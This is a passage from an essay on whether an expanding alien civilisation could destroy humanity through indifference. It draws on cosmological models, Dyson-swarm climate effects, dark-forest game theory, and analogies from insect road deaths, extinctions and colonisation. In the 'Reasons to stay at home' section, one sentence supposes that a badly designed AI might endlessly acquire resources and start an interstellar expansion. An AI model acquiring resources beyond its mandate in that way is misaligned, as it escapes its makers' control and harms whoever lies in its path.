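The warning would be short relative to the journey, as the windshield comparison suggests. According to *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2017), by the time an observer sees an expansion begin, it has already covered a fraction v/c of the distance to them, where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. At 0.99c, it has covered 99% of the distance, but the last 1% of an intergalactic journey would still take a very long time. A bug in front of a car on a motorway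 has almost the whole of the car's approach as warning, because the car moves at about a ten-millionth of the speed of light, but the bug can't do anything useful with that warning.

Suppose, as before, that a civilisation needs 10,000 years to reach technological maturity. An expansion from Andromeda would give that much warning even at 0.99c, but one from the far side of the Milky Way would not at 0.9c or above. The dangerous expansions are therefore those that start nearby, and on Hanson's figures these are rare. Roughly one average galaxy in a million produces a grabby civilisation. The Milky Way has about as many stars as a thousand average galaxies, so its chance of producing one would be about 1 in 1,000.

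An expansion gives less warning if it is not visible at once. In Olson's 2015 model, a thin wave of probes passes through first, and visible engineering follows after a delay, which is 100 million years in the default scenario. The first light from that engineering therefore leaves 100 million years after the first probes. Probes from 100 million light years away would then arrive before any sign of them if they travelled faster than half the speed of light.

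If only the engineering does damage, the delay matters less, because the engineering also reaches the victim's neighbourhood later. Even then, the expansion of the universe can leave the victim without warning. While the builders are at work, expanding space carries the sites the probes have marked further apart, so the visible edge can spread outwards faster than light although nothing in it travels that fast. In one of Olson's more extreme scenarios, with probes at 0.94c and a delay of 800 million years, engineered matter fills 98.8% of the universe today but is visible from only 2.5% of the rest.

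### What an empty sky is evidence of

Astronomers have looked for large-scale engineering in other galaxies and found none. The largest search available to Olson looked for waste heat from about 100,000 nearby galaxies. The lack of detections does not establish that no civilisation is expanding.

Take all the expansions that started some time t ago. Light has reached Earth from those within a distance ct, and the fronts themselves have reached it from those within vt. The volumes of the two spheres are in the ratio (v/c)³, whatever t is. So of all the expansions whose light has had time to arrive, the share whose fronts have not is

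1 − (v/c)³

That is 87.5% at 0.5c, 27% at 0.9c and 3% at 0.99c. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) uses the same factor and also allows for the expansion of the universe.

If expansion fronts travel at 0.99c, 97% of the expansions that anyone here might have seen would already have arrived, leaving nobody here to see them. Observers remain only where no front has yet arrived, and the faster the fronts travel, the fewer expansions those observers will tend to see. In all of Olson's scenarios at 0.9c, the expected number of visible expansions is below one.

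Slow expansions would look large in the sky for a long time before they arrived. Hanson and colleagues find that the absence of any such sight is strong evidence against speeds below about a third of the speed of light. It is good evidence against slow, common expansions, but weak evidence against fast ones that start far away.

Some researchers try to infer more from humanity's existence by using the self-indication assumption, which favours theories in proportion to how many observers like us they predict. A universe with few launches probably has few civilisations, and one with many launches has little empty space left for new ones. Kipping finds that the assumption most favours a universe about 63% full. Olson uses it to calculate the probability that at least one expansion is visible from Earth, and again gets 1 − (v/c)³, though for a different question. Olson calls the assumption the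 weakest link in the argument. Philosophers have disagreed about it for decades, and without it we can infer very little from humanity's existence about how full the universe is.

An expansion might also be hard to see. Armstrong's *Hidden universal expansion* addresses this, and Olson mentions "stealth expansion" by civilisations that do not want to influence potential competitors. Stealth would remove the warning altogether. But an indifferent civilisation has no reason to hide, and one that does hide is worried about somebody, which makes it strategic and perhaps hostile.

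Expansion might still be quiet by nature. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, expects successful expansion to consist of small probes, archives and modest robotic workshops, without galaxy-scale engineering. Probes weighing 10 kilograms and travelling at 0.01c could cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years, and nobody far away would notice. But an expansion that used so few resources would also take little from anyone it passed, so it would be a poor example of the second premise.

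### Reasons to stay at home

The astronomer Milan Ćirković has argued that advanced civilisations are more likely to stay compact and improve how they use what they have than to build empires. One practical reason to think so is that a message takes 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a colony on the far side could hardly take part in anything its founders were doing. A reader of Centauri Dreams asked more bluntly what return anyone would get on a probe that never comes back.

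Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum offer another reason. In Ivliev's summary, civilisations that expand too quickly may collapse, while sustainable ones expand slowly or not at all. Arithmetic supports the first claim. An economy that grows by 1% a year is about 21,000 times as large after a thousand years, but the space inside an expanding front grows only with the cube of time, so no civilisation could keep up that rate for long, however fast it spread. The collapse of the founders would not stop probes that had already left, though.

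These are good reasons to expect that most civilisations stay small. But Olson points out that everyone would have to agree to stay at home, because a single decision to launch one self-copying spacecraft is enough to start an expansion. In the 2017 study, Olson imagines that nearly all advanced species are "monks", indifferent to worldly gain, and suggests that one of them might still start an expansion accidentally by building a badly designed AI that never stops acquiring resources.

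Such arguments make it hard to believe that no civilisation would ever expand, but they are much weaker evidence that one has expanded close enough to affect Earth, because nobody knows how many civilisations there are.

### The chance of being caught young

The first premise applies mainly to young civilisations, so what matters is how often a front would arrive during that stage. Suppose that the stage lasts 10 million years and that fronts reach any given place about once in a billion years. The chance of being caught is

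1 − e^(−10 million/1 billion) ≈ 1%

Hanson's model gives a similar answer. In the faster of two scenarios that Hanson and colleagues set out in detail, fronts move at 0.75c and 1% of grabby civilisations meet another within 6 million years of starting. For a civilisation that stays at home, that time doubles to a little over 12 million years, so slightly under 1% would be caught in the first 10 million.

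Ten million years is also a high estimate of how long a civilisation needs to mature. If it needs only 10,000 years, its chance of being caught before then falls to 1 in 100,000. But a civilisation that never matures, perhaps because it has chosen to live within limits, stays exposed, and its chance of being caught over a billion years is about 63%.

The empty sky improves humanity's odds. If no light from an expansion has arrived yet, its front cannot arrive until the full warning time has passed. On Hanson's figures, each grabby civilisation has roughly a million galaxies to itself, which would fill a cube about 800 million light years across. A front that started that far away and moved at 0.9c could not get here for another 89 million years. To reach humanity within 10 million years, an expansion would have to start unusually close, travel at nearly the speed of light or be very hard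 to see.

Most worlds a front reached would have no civilisation. Earth has had life for at least 3.5 billion years and radio for little more than a century. Even if every living world eventually produced a civilisation, and took as long as Earth did, a front would reach at least 350 living worlds that had not yet produced one for each civilisation it reached that was less than 10 million years old.

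## How harm follows without hostility

Few of the civilisations in an expansion's path would be young enough to be helpless. The third premise is that the newcomers would destroy those few through their ordinary activity unless they took care. How plausible this is depends on the activity, since a probe coasting past would do less harm than builders who wanted to use the Sun.

*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) sorts the possible outcomes of contact by their effect on humanity. Beneficial outcomes include learning science from aliens, or merely finding out that they exist. In the neutral ones, humans never notice the aliens, or find them dull or a mild nuisance. Harm can be intentional, as when aliens eat, enslave or attack people, or unintentional, as with disease, invasive species and runaway machines. Aliens might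 also "accidentally crush us while attempting an unrelated maneuver", which is almost exactly the case of the bug and the windshield. Baum and colleagues compare this to people wiping out species they didn't know existed. They give no probabilities, and warn that a long list of harms doesn't make harm likely.

They class some cases of the windshield argument as unintentional harm and others as intentional. Accidental crushing is unintentional. But they class a civilisation that uses up the Earth while expanding as fast as it sustainably can as intentionally harmful, along with Adams's Vogons. They define intentional harm as harm that the aliens wish to cause, which hardly fits builders who only want the ground or the sunlight. Their term "selfish", for a civilisation that values only itself, fits better because it is close to indifference.

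### Collisions, germs and waste heat

Anything travelling between stars at a useful speed would explode like a bomb if it hit something. Figures in Korhonen's *MAD with aliens?* (2013) imply that each tonne of a craft moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the world's nuclear arsenal. If the brakes failed on one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne probes, it would hit at that speed with about 18 times the energy of the arsenal. That would be a catastrophe, though the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released several hundred times as much energy. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble might spot a slower probe, moving at 0.12c, only 12 to 24 hours before impact.

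But a stray probe would almost certainly miss. The Earth fills about one part in 550 million of the disc inside its orbit, so a probe crossing that disc at a random point has about that chance of hitting it. The senders could reduce the chance further by aiming slightly to one side. An accidental collision, the event most like a bug hitting a windshield, is therefore among the least likely ways for a civilisation to end.

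Contamination needs closer contact. Alien germs could be devastating because nobody on Earth would have any immunity, but Baum and colleagues point out that the germs might be unable to live in human bodies because they evolved separately. They might attack crops or livestock instead. Visitors could prevent this by staying off the planet, and machines need not carry any germs.

Waste heat is harder to avoid. Whatever energy a civilisation collects from a star and uses on the spot, it must eventually give off as heat. Suppose that it considerately builds its collectors outside the Earth's orbit, so that the Earth keeps its sunlight. The Earth then sits inside a warm shell. If the shell is complete and lies d times as far from the Sun as the Earth does, each square metre of the Earth receives an extra

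H ≈ 1,360/d² watts

Sunlight delivers 1,360 watts to a square metre facing the Sun at the Earth's distance. The shell's outer face has to radiate as much energy as its inner face receives from the Sun, and the inner face is at least as warm as the outer one.

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its surface. A shell around the Sun at Jupiter's distance would add 50 watts per square metre and warm the planet by more than 10 °C. A shell at the distance of Mars would eventually boil the oceans, while one at Neptune's distance would add only 1.5 watts, less than half the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Builders who meant no harm could overheat the Earth if they failed to calculate this effect. They could prevent it by building further out or leaving wide gaps for the heat to escape.

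A harmful message is the only side effect that requires no travel. Scientific American's *Bad Aliens, Meme Armor, and Intelligence in the Universe* describes friendly aliens who accidentally wreck human culture from a distance, perhaps by proving that the universe will end in a year. It compares this to showing a medieval baron how to make a nuclear weapon. Baum and colleagues add that aliens might describe their own biology to help humans guard against their diseases, and that somebody might use the description to make such a disease. The senders could prevent this by saying less, and the receivers by being careful about what they build. An indifferent civilisation is unlikely to do this kind of harm because it wouldn't bother to send a message.

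### Taking the light

Taking resources is more dangerous because it doesn't depend on bad luck. *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023) recounts Dyson's 1960 proposal to spread the mass of Jupiter into a shell two or three metres thick that would catch all of the Sun's light. Dyson later added that it is possible to take planets apart. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes making separate collectors from a planet's mantle. Launching them takes less energy where gravity is weak, which favours Mercury or Mars over the Earth. Korhonen also expects asteroids and gas giants to be more attractive than inner planets. So miners might well leave the Earth's rock until last, but the finished swarm could still take the Earth's sunlight.

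The effect on the Earth depends on where the energy goes. If the collectors lie between the Earth and the Sun and use the energy there, they re-emit all of it as infrared, so the Earth goes dark but stays warm. If they send the energy away, perhaps to launch more probes, the Earth cools as well.

The cooling does damage early. Losing 1% of sunlight has more than half the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, in the opposite direction. *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth* (Obase, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) uses a climate model in which a doubling warms the world by 3.9 °C, so a 1% loss would eventually cool it by more than 2 °C. Tambora's eruption in 1815 cooled the world by perhaps half a degree, and harvests failed in New England and western Europe the next year.

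When Obase and colleagues cut sunlight by 4% in a climate model, sea ice spread over about a fifth of the ocean, and snow began to last all year on some of the land. Snow reflects up to 85% of the light that falls on it and bare soil about 30%, so each new snowfield cools the planet further. With a 6% cut, the whole ocean froze over after about 1,330 years, and with a 9% cut, after about 430. Earlier models needed cuts of 8–10.5% to freeze over. According to *Interaction between vegetation and Snowball phases in the late Proterozoic Earth* (2026), vegetation on land makes a global freeze less likely, but the cold would be killing those plants.

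*Competing climates of the present-day Earth* (2026) puts the average temperature of a frozen Earth at about −41 °C, with ice sheets over all the land. Obase and colleagues find that much of the northern land still thaws in summer, partly because their model doesn't let ice sheets grow. Farmers would gain little from the thaw, because hardly any rain or snow reaches inland areas once ice covers the ocean. They would probably have stopped farming centuries earlier, as frost and lasting snow moved towards the equator.

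The estimate of centuries applies if the light falls once and then stays at the lower level. A swarm that builds more of itself would keep blocking more light. It needs fewer than seven doublings to go from blocking 1% of the light to blocking all of it, so if it doubled every ten years, the Earth would be dark within a lifetime. Plants can't use infrared for photosynthesis, so crops would then fail whether or not the planet had cooled, and stored grain would last only months.

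Humans could make up for a small loss of warmth with greenhouse gases, but offsetting a 6% cut in sunlight would take nearly four doublings of carbon dioxide, and no amount of it would replace the lost light. The builders could prevent the disaster by leaving a gap for the Earth, which catches less than a billionth of the Sun's output. This route to harm supports the third premise better than the others do, because any civilisation that used whole stars would cause this harm by default.

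### Everything else claimed

Suppose the builders leave the solar system alone and take everything around it. This is pre-emption in the sense of taking something before others can, without attacking anyone. Nobody dies, but humanity keeps only one star in the galaxy. If humanity's energy use grew by 1% a year, it would reach the Sun's entire output in about 3,000 years and then have to stop growing. In about a billion years, when the ageing Sun makes the Earth too hot to live on, people would need someone else's permission to move to another star.

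Baum and colleagues don't list this scenario. It is a mild form of displacement because humanity would lose much of its independence, even though it never had the stars that were taken. The builders could prevent this by leaving some nearby stars unclaimed, or the young civilisation could settle those stars first, if it had time.

### Failing to see anyone there

Builders would leave a gap or a reserve only if they thought there was somebody to leave it for. Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans*, accept the usual argument that any being able to cross interstellar space must be more intelligent than humans, but deny that it must therefore understand human intelligence, or even recognise it. People don't regard fish as intelligent in the way humans are, though fish might be intelligent by some measure that people haven't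 thought of. Visitors who saw humans as people see fish would not recognise cities, radio signals or mathematics as the work of minds.

Their reasons mostly concern how intelligence arises. They argue that human intelligence made up for a body without natural weapons or defences, and that a better-equipped species might have developed a very different kind. Humans evolved almost entirely without modern science, which is only a few centuries old, so other intelligent species need not have it. They also draw on feminist philosophy for the idea that social position shapes what people know, and alien societies might be as unfamiliar as alien bodies.

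This shows that non-recognition is possible, but not that it is likely. A civilisation that can travel between stars must be good at predicting how matter behaves, and the Earth's radio emissions are hard to predict without supposing that something on the surface is making them. But noticing this might not help us much, since people plough up termite mounds even though they know that termites build them.

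Szocik and Abylkasymova expect such visitors to be morally indifferent, which could be good or bad for humans. If the visitors valued life of any kind, they might protect humans much as space agencies try not to contaminate places that may once have held life. If they didn't, their landing might kill people, and they would notice no more than humans notice insects on a road. On balance, Szocik and Abylkasymova think non-recognition is better for humanity than recognition, because visitors wouldn't attack a rival they couldn't recognise. They also assume that these visitors would find nothing attractive on Earth, but that doesn't follow, because a civilisation could fail to see that humans think and still want Earth's sunlight.

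Scientific American suggests that the likeliest visitors would be no cleverer than jellyfish. They would drift through space by instinct and settle on useful resources, perhaps like locusts, and no message could change what they did.

### Absorption

A stronger civilisation could also displace a weaker one by trading with it. Baum and colleagues imagine aliens who want humans as customers, pets or miners, and say this could turn out well or badly. Korhonen is more hopeful because of comparative advantage, the principle that even a party that is worse at everything can gain by specialising in what it is least bad at. But the principle doesn't guarantee that a party earns enough to live on. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in some tasks after tractors arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed.

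Absorption can also happen without trade. If the visitors' libraries held the answers to every open question in physics, few students would spend ten years working on one, and after a few generations people might depend entirely on machines they couldn't repair. Baum and colleagues suggest that aliens who wanted to preserve humanity might reveal themselves gradually, but an indifferent civilisation would have no reason to do so. The weaker side could try to limit contact, as Japan did for two centuries before Perry arrived.

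### Explanations that need a motive

The best-known accounts of how aliens might destroy humanity require a motive, usually fear. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, separates this danger from harm without hostility, basing one argument on the dark forest and the other on galactic colonisation.

Civilisations in Liu's dark forest hide and shoot partly because they keep expanding while the amount of matter stays the same. They also cannot be sure that another civilisation is peaceful, or that it believes they are peaceful. A less advanced neighbour may leap ahead before they can find out.

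Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, raise a similar fear from the philosophy of language. They argue that people learn an unknown language by interacting with its speakers, so two civilisations exchanging signals between stars could never establish what anything meant. Unable to communicate, each may strike because it fears that the other will. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, reply that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest many undetected ones, and that something may be preventing attacks.

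Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, calculates how much such unseen parties matter. Suppose that, with nobody else around, striking first would give a civilisation m more periods of expected survival than waiting. Then striking is sure to remain the better bet only if the chance that an unseen party intervenes is no more than

m/(m + a(n − 1))

where a is the chance of surviving a period without being attacked and n is the number of periods considered after the first. In Dam's example the neighbour is certain to attack, a is 0.9, n is 2 and m is 0.72, so the limit is about 44%. Over 200 periods it falls to about 4%. It never reaches 50%, because an onlooker might punish a strike or help a civilisation that held back. The exception is a civilisation that knows every other choice would be fatal.

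Berserkers are probes that seek out other civilisations and destroy them before they can become dangerous. The name comes from Fred Saberhagen's science-fiction stories. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) argues that a civilisation travelling at nearly the speed of light would have strong reasons either to hide or to send out berserkers, because threats could appear with almost no warning. A berserker might be the same machine as a probe that builds collectors, but it would look for inhabited worlds, whereas the collector-building probe would start with whichever worlds were most convenient.

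Korhonen uses Cold War history to examine the first strike. In 1954 an American study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough hydrogen bombs to be a serious threat. The group reasoned that war would come sooner or later and would be worse the longer it was delayed. A civilisation confined to one star might reason in the same way about any neighbour capable of interstellar travel, because the neighbour's ability to do harm would be threat enough.

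Korhonen thinks it would usually be a mistake. An attacker escapes punishment only if it finds all the important targets, hits them, destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and has no third party to fear. If it is 95% sure of each, the chance of punishment is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

and if it is 90% sure, the chance is 34%. Even a few thousand survivors could repopulate a planet. Korhonen says that 5,000 people growing by 1% a year would reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. It would actually take about 1,400, but this is still very soon for an attacker that wanted lasting safety.

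This is reassuring about deliberate attacks by civilisations that have something to fear. Korhonen adds that a civilisation with no reason to fear humanity would have little reason to destroy it, but sets aside carelessness and accidents, which are the subject of the windshield argument.

### What the weaker side could do

A fearful civilisation and an indifferent one call for nearly opposite responses.

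| Response | If the stronger side is afraid | If it is indifferent | If it fails to recognise minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Helps if it works | No use | No use |
| Surrender or a show of harmlessness | May help if the other side believes it | No use | No use |
| Threatening to retaliate | May deter an attack or provoke one | Helps only if it makes the work more costly | May look like a natural hazard |
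| Getting noticed | Dangerous | Helps if it has even a little sympathy | May help if it values other minds |

Much of the published advice addresses harm that a civilisation might do out of fear. Baum and colleagues suggest that humanity should avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation and limit its greenhouse gas emissions, partly because aliens could detect them in the atmosphere. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) takes games from Liu's novels, and according to Dam, staying hidden is the best policy in one of them whatever anyone else does.

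Szocik and Abylkasymova also recommend doing everything possible to avoid detection, which is odd given their own example, since an insect on a road is no safer for being hard to see. Hiding would protect humans from visitors who wanted to destroy any life they found, a possibility they also consider. But it could make matters worse if the visitors wanted to build a swarm around the Sun, because Earth would look empty and the builders would see no reason to leave a gap for it.

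Surrender also fails. It offers safety to a fearful enemy, but an indifferent civilisation already feels safe and can take the light without anyone's consent.

Attracting attention is risky while nobody knows what kind of civilisation is listening. Korhonen considers the risk fairly low, because a frightened civilisation would have to consider that a message might be a trap set by a stronger one. The choice would be easier if astronomers saw a civilisation expanding towards the Sun and consuming every star in its path, inhabited or not. It would arrive even if humanity stayed silent, so humanity would have little to lose by sending a signal.

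## What cars and insects, extinctions and colonial contact show

Nobody has seen civilisations from different stars meet, but people have hit insects with cars, driven other species to extinction and taken land from one another, and researchers have counted many of the losses. These cases give some idea of how often a stronger party destroys a weaker one without wanting to, and what it is usually doing at the time.

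### Insects on the road

In 2011 the Dutch biologist Arnold van Vliet asked drivers to count the dead insects on their front number plates. About 250 cars drove 30,874 kilometres over six weeks and collected 17,836 insects, according to CarAdvice's *Cars kill trillions of bugs in Australia every year*. The German broadcaster DW reports that van Vliet used a rate of two insects per 10 kilometres. Dutch cars travel about 16.7 billion kilometres a month, which gives 3.3 billion insects a month on number plates alone. The front of a car is at least 40 times as large as its plate, so van Vliet estimated that Dutch cars hit 133 billion insects a month, or 800 billion in half a year.

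That is about 80 insects for every 10 kilometres. The figure may be too low, because van Vliet assumed two insects per 10 kilometres on the plate, while 17,836 insects in 30,874 kilometres is nearly six. It is unclear why van Vliet used the lower number. Or the figure may be too high, because multiplying by 40 assumes that insects hit the whole front of the car as often as they hit the plate, and the air flowing over a sloping windshield carries some of them clear.

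In Canada, researchers led by James Baxter-Gilbert counted dead insects on the roadside instead. Bad Beekeeping Blog's *Ending the Senseless Roadside Carnage (of bugs)* (2016) describes how two or three people walked the same 2 kilometres of Ontario highway every morning for two summers, collecting dead insects. They found about 117,000, but more than 90,000 of these came from one outbreak of flies in May 2013. From such counts, Baxter-Gilbert and colleagues estimated in 2015 that vehicles could be killing hundreds of billions of pollinating insects across North America each summer. The method misses insects that stick to cars or bounce into the trees, but a short stretch of road where one outbreak supplied most of the insects is also a weak basis for estimating deaths across a continent.

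These numbers are small next to the number of insects alive. On his blog, the bee ecologist Ron Miksha guesses that vehicles might kill over a trillion insects a year worldwide, out of ten quintillion, or one in ten million. If the Dutch figures are right, a trillion is much too low, but even a thousand times as many would be only one in ten thousand.

The effect near a busy road can be much greater. Miksha's van hit three bees while passing a bee yard, and he calculated that if every vehicle did the same, the yard would lose 30,000 bees in a month, more than half the foragers of a productive hive. In Utah, researchers fixed sticky traps to car bumpers and estimated that vehicles in the region probably kill tens of millions of bees a day, according to Science News' *Bees flying near cars are dying by the millions*. The researchers suspect that rainwater running off desert roads feeds flowers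 along the verges, which attract bees to the traffic, according to The Wildlife Society's *Bees face road mortality*.

It is harder to tell whether such losses make insects scarcer. Martin, Graham and colleagues, in *Flying insect abundance declines with increasing road traffic*, compared ten pairs of rural roads in Ontario. The two roads in each pair had similar surroundings, but the busier ones carried on average about nine times as many vehicles. The researchers drove a pickup truck with sticky traps on its grille and roof along all of them. It hit 23.5% fewer insects per kilometre on the busy roads, as expected if traffic had reduced the local population. But pollution or unsuitable roadside plants might explain part of the difference, and insects may avoid busy roads. Martin and colleagues suggest checking whether the species most likely to die on roads are also the ones that traffic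 reduces most, in which case collisions are probably to blame.

### Why insects are declining

A reader of Bad Beekeeping Blog remembers family drives from Philadelphia to upstate New York in the 1960s, when the driver had to stop several times to wash insects off the windshield. The same drive now needs no washing. In Britain, volunteers found 59% fewer insects on their number plates in 2025 than in 2021, according to Buglife's *New data suggest that insect life continues to decline* (2025). Buglife uses cars only to measure the decline, and the threats it wants to reduce are pesticide use, habitat loss and climate change.

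Other estimates of the decline vary. *Ecological dark matter* (Crocker, 2026) cites a German survey in which the mass of flying insects fell by 76% in 27 years, but also a global average decline for land insects of about 9% a decade, which would be 22% over the same period. *Systematic Continental Scale Monitoring by Weather Surveillance Radar Shows Fewer Insects* (Tielens, Stepanian and Kelly, 2025) found no overall decline in ten years of American weather radar data, with gains in some places and losses in others. *Cinderella Biodiversity* (Bourhis, Milne and colleagues, 2026) reports rising numbers of small, neglected insects and spiders in British traps.

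The answer also depends on when the counting starts. *Ninety-year trends reveal sharpest insect declines in the mid-twentieth century* (Neff, Bollmann and colleagues, 2026) used 1.2 million Swiss records of butterflies and of beetles that live on dead wood. The average number of butterfly species in an area was 12% lower in 2021 than in 1930. But looking only at the last four decades would show a rise of 6.5%, because most of the decline had already happened.

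None of these studies attributes much of the decline to traffic. In *Worldwide decline of the entomofauna*, Sánchez-Bayo and Wyckhuys reviewed 73 reports of insect decline and tallied the proposed causes. Habitat change accounted for 49.7%, pollution for 25.8%, biological factors such as disease and introduced species for 17.6%, and climate change for 6.9%. Collisions are not listed separately, although land taken for transport counts as habitat change. These percentages are shares of the reports, not of the insects lost. Sánchez-Bayo and Wyckhuys searched specifically for studies that mentioned decline, so they were bound to find a lot of it.

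Halsch, Elphick and colleagues (2025) examined 175 reviews and similar papers in *Meta-synthesis reveals interconnections among apparent drivers of insect biodiversity loss*. Those papers most often named the intensification of farming as the root cause, and the meta-synthesis does not mention road deaths when it discusses other causes. That omission alone is only weak evidence that traffic matters little, because few people may have studied road deaths. Crocker adds that researchers have monitored very few landscapes well enough to say how much each cause contributes. Nobody can therefore give a reliable percentage for traffic, but it is probably small.

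In Switzerland, tractors seem to have done more harm than cars. Neff and colleagues measured mechanisation by the number of tractors per square kilometre, and found that butterflies did worse in the regions and decades where farms were mechanising fastest. Tractors can eliminate butterflies without hitting them. Farmers with better machines enlarged their fields, removed hedges and other features, and replaced permanent grassland, which left many butterflies with nowhere to live. Among the butterflies most tied to a particular habitat, the average number of species fell by 41%.

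A road is therefore a better example of how people harm insects than a windshield, and a ploughed field is better still. Most of the harm comes from people using the insects' land for something else, as with the anthill in the flooded valley.

Pesticides are a less clear example of destruction without malice, because farmers spray insecticide to kill pests, which is strategic hostility. But the spray also kills many insects that farmers aren't targeting. Few farmers want to kill butterflies, yet in a study of the American Midwest that Crocker cites, insecticides were among the strongest correlates of butterfly decline.

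### How species go extinct

People have also changed the habitats of larger animals. *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?* (2026) gives the usual estimates that people have significantly altered about 75% of the land and that about a million species face extinction.

In 2019 IPBES, the international panel that reviews research on biodiversity for governments, ranked the direct causes of nature's recent decline. Changes in the use of land and sea came first, followed by direct exploitation (mainly hunting, fishing and logging), climate change, pollution and invasive species. In the sea, exploitation came first. A 2022 synthesis by Pedro Jaureguiberry and colleagues kept the top two causes in the same order but moved pollution up to third. The order may change again, because *Ongoing over-exploitation and delayed responses to environmental change* (2023)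 predicts that climate change will do more damage as the world warms.

*LIFE* (2025), a paper on mapping how land use affects extinctions, reports that agriculture threatens 70% of land vertebrate species and logging 46%. These are presumably percentages of species already in danger, since most land vertebrate species are not. They add up to more than 100% because many species face both threats.

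Most people who destroy habitat are indifferent to the animals living in it. Someone who clears a forest to grow soya wants the land, and would clear it just the same if the forest had no monkeys in it, because the monkeys' deaths do nothing for the crop.

Hunting is deliberate, but it rarely involves hatred. Whalers killed whales for their oil. They needed the whales, whereas a driver doesn't need the bug and a farmer doesn't need the monkey, so whaling is closer to what Wells's Martians do to people. Even in hunting and fishing, some of the killing is a side effect. Albatrosses drown when they take the bait from longline fishing hooks, and the crew loses bait and gains nothing.

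People have also tried to wipe out animals they saw as a threat. Farmers in Tasmania blamed thylacines, striped marsupial predators also known as Tasmanian tigers, for killing sheep, so the government paid bounties on 2,184 of them between 1888 and 1909. Disease and habitat loss may also have contributed to their extinction. The last known thylacine died in Hobart's zoo in September 1936, less than two months after the government legally protected the species.

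The extinctions most like a bug hitting a windshield are probably those caused by animals that people brought with them. In the 1890s, lighthouse keepers moved to Stephens Island in New Zealand to run a light that protected ships, and cats arrived at about the same time. Within a few years the cats had wiped out the last population of a tiny flightless wren, though running the lighthouse didn't require killing the birds.

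Such cases are common. In 2023 IPBES reported that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16%. This is consistent with their low place in the 2019 ranking, which covers all kinds of damage to nature, not only extinctions. Many of the recorded extinctions happened on islands, where a species has nowhere else to live.

### How much protection conservation gives

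People do sometimes take care, which counts against the fourth premise. About 17.6% of the world's land and inland waters and 8.4% of the sea now have some form of protection. In 2022 governments agreed to aim for 30% of each by 2030.

Friederike Bolam and colleagues estimated in 2020 that conservation had prevented 28 to 48 bird and mammal extinctions since 1993. About 15 bird and mammal species were lost or probably lost in the same period, so without conservation the total would have been about three to four times as high. The conservationists gained little for themselves by saving most of these species, so a dominant species can evidently care enough about weaker ones to give up some land and money.

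But a reserve protects a species only from threats that stop at its boundary. The German survey that found a 76% fall in flying insects took place in protected areas, and Crocker warns that reserves surrounded by heavy pesticide use will remain vulnerable. Similarly, marking the Earth as a reserve would protect very little if the same civilisation then built a swarm of collectors around the Sun.

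People also care much more about some species than about others. Halsch and colleagues found that almost half of the proposals about particular kinds of insects concerned honeybees and bumblebees, which make up about 0.2% of the known species in their order. Bees pollinate crops, and many people like them. The researchers expect money and practical help to follow the same pattern, which would leave out most insects, including many in greater danger.

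Care can also come too late. In the 1990s, Switzerland began paying farmers to look after habitats, which probably helped stop the decline in butterflies, but butterfly species numbers have not returned to their 1930 level. The thylacine gained legal protection when perhaps one animal was left. A species that survives in a few places can last some decades until people change their minds, but one that lives in a single place may not.

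Conservation therefore weakens the argument but does not refute it. If aliens were like humans, they might protect a weaker civilisation, and would be more likely to do so if they found it useful or likeable.

### Columbus and the epidemics

Hawking compared the arrival of aliens to Columbus's landing in America, which he said had not turned out very well for the Native Americans. Historians mostly agree about the outcome but disagree about how much of it came from disease and how much from what the colonists did.

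In a widely cited 2019 paper, Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated that about 60 million people lived in the Americas in 1492 and that the population had fallen by about 90% by 1600. Other estimates of the 1492 population range from under 10 million to over 100 million. Smallpox, measles and influenza killed huge numbers of people. In 1976 the historian Alfred Crosby popularised the term "virgin soil epidemics" for outbreaks among people who have had no contact with a disease in living memory and so have almost no immunity to it.

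If disease did nearly all of the killing, much of the catastrophe was a side effect. Few of the Europeans who carried smallpox across the Atlantic meant to spread it, and nobody in 1500 knew that viruses existed.

More recent historians have objected that this understates the colonists' responsibility. David Jones, a historian of medicine, argued in 2003 that differences in immunity explain much less than people assume, and that poverty, hunger and social disruption made the epidemics far worse. Sick people often survive if someone brings them water and food, but nobody can do so when whole families are ill at once or the healthy adults are away at forced labour. People who are hungry, or crowded into missions and mining camps, also catch diseases more easily. Populations normally recover from epidemics, as Europe's eventually did after the Black Death, but they can't if conquest keeps driving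 people from their fields and separating husbands from wives.

Columbus's colony on Hispaniola, the island now shared by Haiti and the Dominican Republic, is strong evidence for this view. The Spanish made the Taíno pay tribute in gold and later forced them to work in mines and on farms. The demographer Massimo Livi Bacci put the population in 1492 at 200,000 to 300,000, and a Spanish count in 1514 found about 26,000. The first well-documented smallpox epidemic on the island began at the end of 1518, after the population had already fallen by roughly nine-tenths. The 1492 figure is very uncertain, with estimates from tens of thousands to several million, and some historians suspect that an earlier disease, perhaps influenza, went largely unrecorded. But forced labour, hunger and violence must have caused much of the decline.

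The colonists on Hispaniola were driven by greed, and they needed the Taíno alive to dig for gold. In 1512 the Spanish crown issued laws that limited how harshly settlers could treat them, but the Taíno kept dying, and the colonists replaced them with enslaved people from other islands and from Africa. A selfish reason to keep the weaker side alive was not enough to save it, because each colonist gained by overworking people, while the eventual labour shortage was shared by everyone.

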